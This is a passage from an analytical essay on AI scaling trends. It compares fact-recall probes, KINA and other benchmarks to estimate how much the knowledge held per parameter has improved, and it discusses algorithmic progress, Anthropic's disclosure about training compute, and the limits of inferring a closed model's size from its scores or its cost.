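so that β₂ is the monthly change in score for a model of fixed size. If equivalent size doubled every 3.5 months, β₂ would be β₁ × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5, which Li puts at 0.0129, or more than 15 percentage points a year. The fitted value was 0.0013, or 1.6 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033.

That is indistinguishable from zero, though the interval includes slow progress. Dividing by the slope for size, 0.149, converts these figures into parameters. The central estimate corresponds to a 27% rise in equivalent size each year, and the top of the interval to an 84% rise, or a doubling about every 14 months. Both are far below the elevenfold annual rise that the Densing Law implies.

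The result has held up well. Sturb and LawrenceC, who found serious faults in Li's size estimates, refitted the trend in the first version of the data with separate allowances for each developer and each model family. They also tried excluding the models that reason before answering, excluding the models Li had used to sort the questions, and changing the scoring rule. The monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero.

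Li also collected published scores on better-known tests and fitted the same formula to each:

| Test | Open models | Change per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Li's probes | 100 | +0.13 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science problems) | 30 | +1.99 points |

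Models of a given size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Li attributes this to better training, which can pack a skill into fewer parameters, whereas an arbitrary fact always takes up about the same number of bits. This is plausible but probably too strict. Allen-Zhu and Li found in experiments with invented biographies that a model can waste most of its capacity when its training text is full of rare, useless facts. Better text could therefore improve recall without adding parameters. Either developers haven't improved recall much this way, or something has hidden the improvement, perhaps the newer models' more frequent refusals.

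Li overstates his result by calling it a falsification of the Densing Law. Xiao and colleagues measured density on MMLU and on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. They also tracked the best model at each date, while Li's fit describes the average model. Sturb and LawrenceC say that the law fails on Li's questions but was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts.

### The KINA results

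A newer test of knowledge seems to show the opposite. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced KINA, a set of 899 questions from 261 fields, and reported scores for 42 models, including two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models in several sizes. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 7.6 points in the Qwen3 family and 14.8 points in the newer Qwen3.5 family.

A line through the scores of the six standard Qwen3 models that aren't mixtures of experts gives an equivalent size for each Qwen3.5 model:

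| Qwen3.5 model | KINA score | Equivalent Qwen3 size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 16.7 | 1.1 billion | 1.3 |
| 2 billion | 20.5 | 3.5 billion | 1.7 |
| 4 billion | 28.5 | 40 billion | 10 |
| 9 billion | 30.1 | 64 billion | 7 |
| 27 billion | 39.4 | 1.1 trillion | 40 |

The trillion-parameter figure in the last row is very unreliable, because it depends on extending the line far beyond the largest of those six models, which has 32 billion parameters. But the ratios in the table rise so steeply that no single number can describe how much more efficient the new generation is. The smallest Qwen3.5 is barely better than a Qwen3 of the same size.

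These results don't contradict Li's, because KINA measures more than recall. Each question lists at least six statements, and each of the ten options is a different combination of them, so the model has to judge the statements together. A model that judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right 26% of the time. At 85% per statement, it would get all six right 38% of the time. Real scores won't follow this exactly, because the ten options narrow the choice. A modest improvement in judgement can therefore raise the score a lot without the model learning many more facts.

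Two of KINA's results support this reading. Qwen3-4B scored 21.5%, and a version of the same size with extra training in reasoning scored 24.8%, closing nearly half the gap to Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 28.5%. Web search raised the scores of five leading models by only 1.5 to 5.2 points, compared with the 52 points that Tavily reported for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. If missing facts were the main obstacle on KINA, search should have helped much more.

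The scores also seem to improve at about the same rate as exam scores. The two Qwen generations came out less than a year apart, so the seven-point difference between the 4-billion-parameter models is a gain of roughly 0.6 points a month or more. That is close to the rate for MMLU and several times the rate for Li's probes.

Still, KINA doesn't rule out that Qwen3.5 models know more facts for their size. Jin and colleagues think better training text probably contributed to the steeper slope, but they caution that differences in later training could also explain it. Li's formula assumes that a tenfold increase in parameters has the same effect in every year. If one developer's larger models had improved and its smallest had not, averaging over 100 models might barely show it. Comparing the two Qwen generations on simple recall questions, with reasoning switched off, would show whether the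 Qwen3.5 models do know more for their size.

### Algorithmic progress

Forecasters call it algorithmic progress when better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-modelling performance has halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates recent gains at about sixfold a year.

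Ho and colleagues' estimate combines many tests using item response theory, in which a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this puts models and tests on one scale even when each model has taken only some of the tests. The result depends less on any single test, but the scale still mixes skills that improve at different rates. A sixfold gain on that scale doesn't imply that a model can hold the same facts with a sixth of the parameters.

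Some forecasts multiply these ratios. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines a four- to fivefold yearly increase in training compute with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, so "effective" training compute grows more than tenfold a year. Including improvements made after the main training raises this to more than thirtyfold. Actual compute grew about 11,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Four years of threefold efficiency gains multiply that by 81, so effective compute grew nearly 900,000-fold. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, the multiplier would be 1,296 and the total 16 times larger. Davidson and colleagues had said it was unclear how much several improvements would yield in combination, or how their value changes with scale. Multiplying yearly rates doesn't account for either uncertainty.

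Such estimates also require knowing how much compute went into each model, which most leading companies keep secret. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the leader of the 2020 study of scaling laws, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest models may have used more. He added that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) mentions a clarification that the 10²⁶ figure includes later training as well as pretraining.

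*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, released in 2023. If the trend of fourfold annual growth had continued for three years, it would have given 1.3 × 10²⁷, at least 13 times as much as most of the 2026 Claude models used.

If outsiders overestimate the compute behind a good model, they underestimate algorithmic progress, because the model reached its score with less compute than they thought. Suppose a forecaster compares models three years apart and finds efficiency gains of sixfold a year, or 216-fold in total. If the newer model really used a third of the assumed compute, the total gain is 648-fold, or about 8.7-fold a year. Whether Ho and colleagues' figure needs such a correction depends on how much it relies on compute estimates for closed models.

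### Inferring what a closed model is made of

Someone who knows a closed model's scores might hope to work backwards to its size or training compute. General test scores are a poor basis for this. Kaplan compares the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
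| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores lower than o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A formula based on size and pretraining data would either exclude these gains entirely or count them as extra parameters.

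Recall of obscure facts is a better guide because it has changed little over time for models of a given size, but it can have the same problem. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its score on Li's probes by 17.3 points, which corresponds to a twelvefold increase in parameters on his line. GPT-4o and o3 scored 65.4% and 76.9%, or about 390 billion and 2.1 trillion parameters on the same line. If their nearly equal losses mean that the underlying models are similar in size, which is only a guess, most of that fivefold difference comes from something other than stored facts.

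Refusals distort the estimates in the other direction, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4. Taken literally, Li's figures imply that Claude Opus shrank from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in 4.8. His margin of error is therefore realistic only for a model that answers as freely as the open models he used to fit the line.

We also can't calculate training compute from an estimate of size alone, because it depends on the number of training tokens and the share of parameters active for each one. Training a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, on about 17 trillion tokens would take 10²⁶ operations. If only a tenth of the parameters were active, the same compute would be enough for 170 trillion tokens. We therefore can't work out the size of Anthropic's models from its disclosure, or use Li's estimates of their size to determine whether training them took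 more or less than 10²⁶ operations.

Prices and spending are only weak evidence of a model's size. According to Xiao and colleagues, the price of using a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of 267 between December 2022 and August 2024. A density that doubled every 3.3 months would have grown by a factor of about 67 over those 20 months. Xiao and colleagues attribute part of the difference to better software for running models, so a low price doesn't show that a model is small.

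Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A recent chip might plausibly do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour. At those rates, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Outsiders can't tell from the total how much was spent on any one model and how much on experiments, failed runs and answering users' questions.
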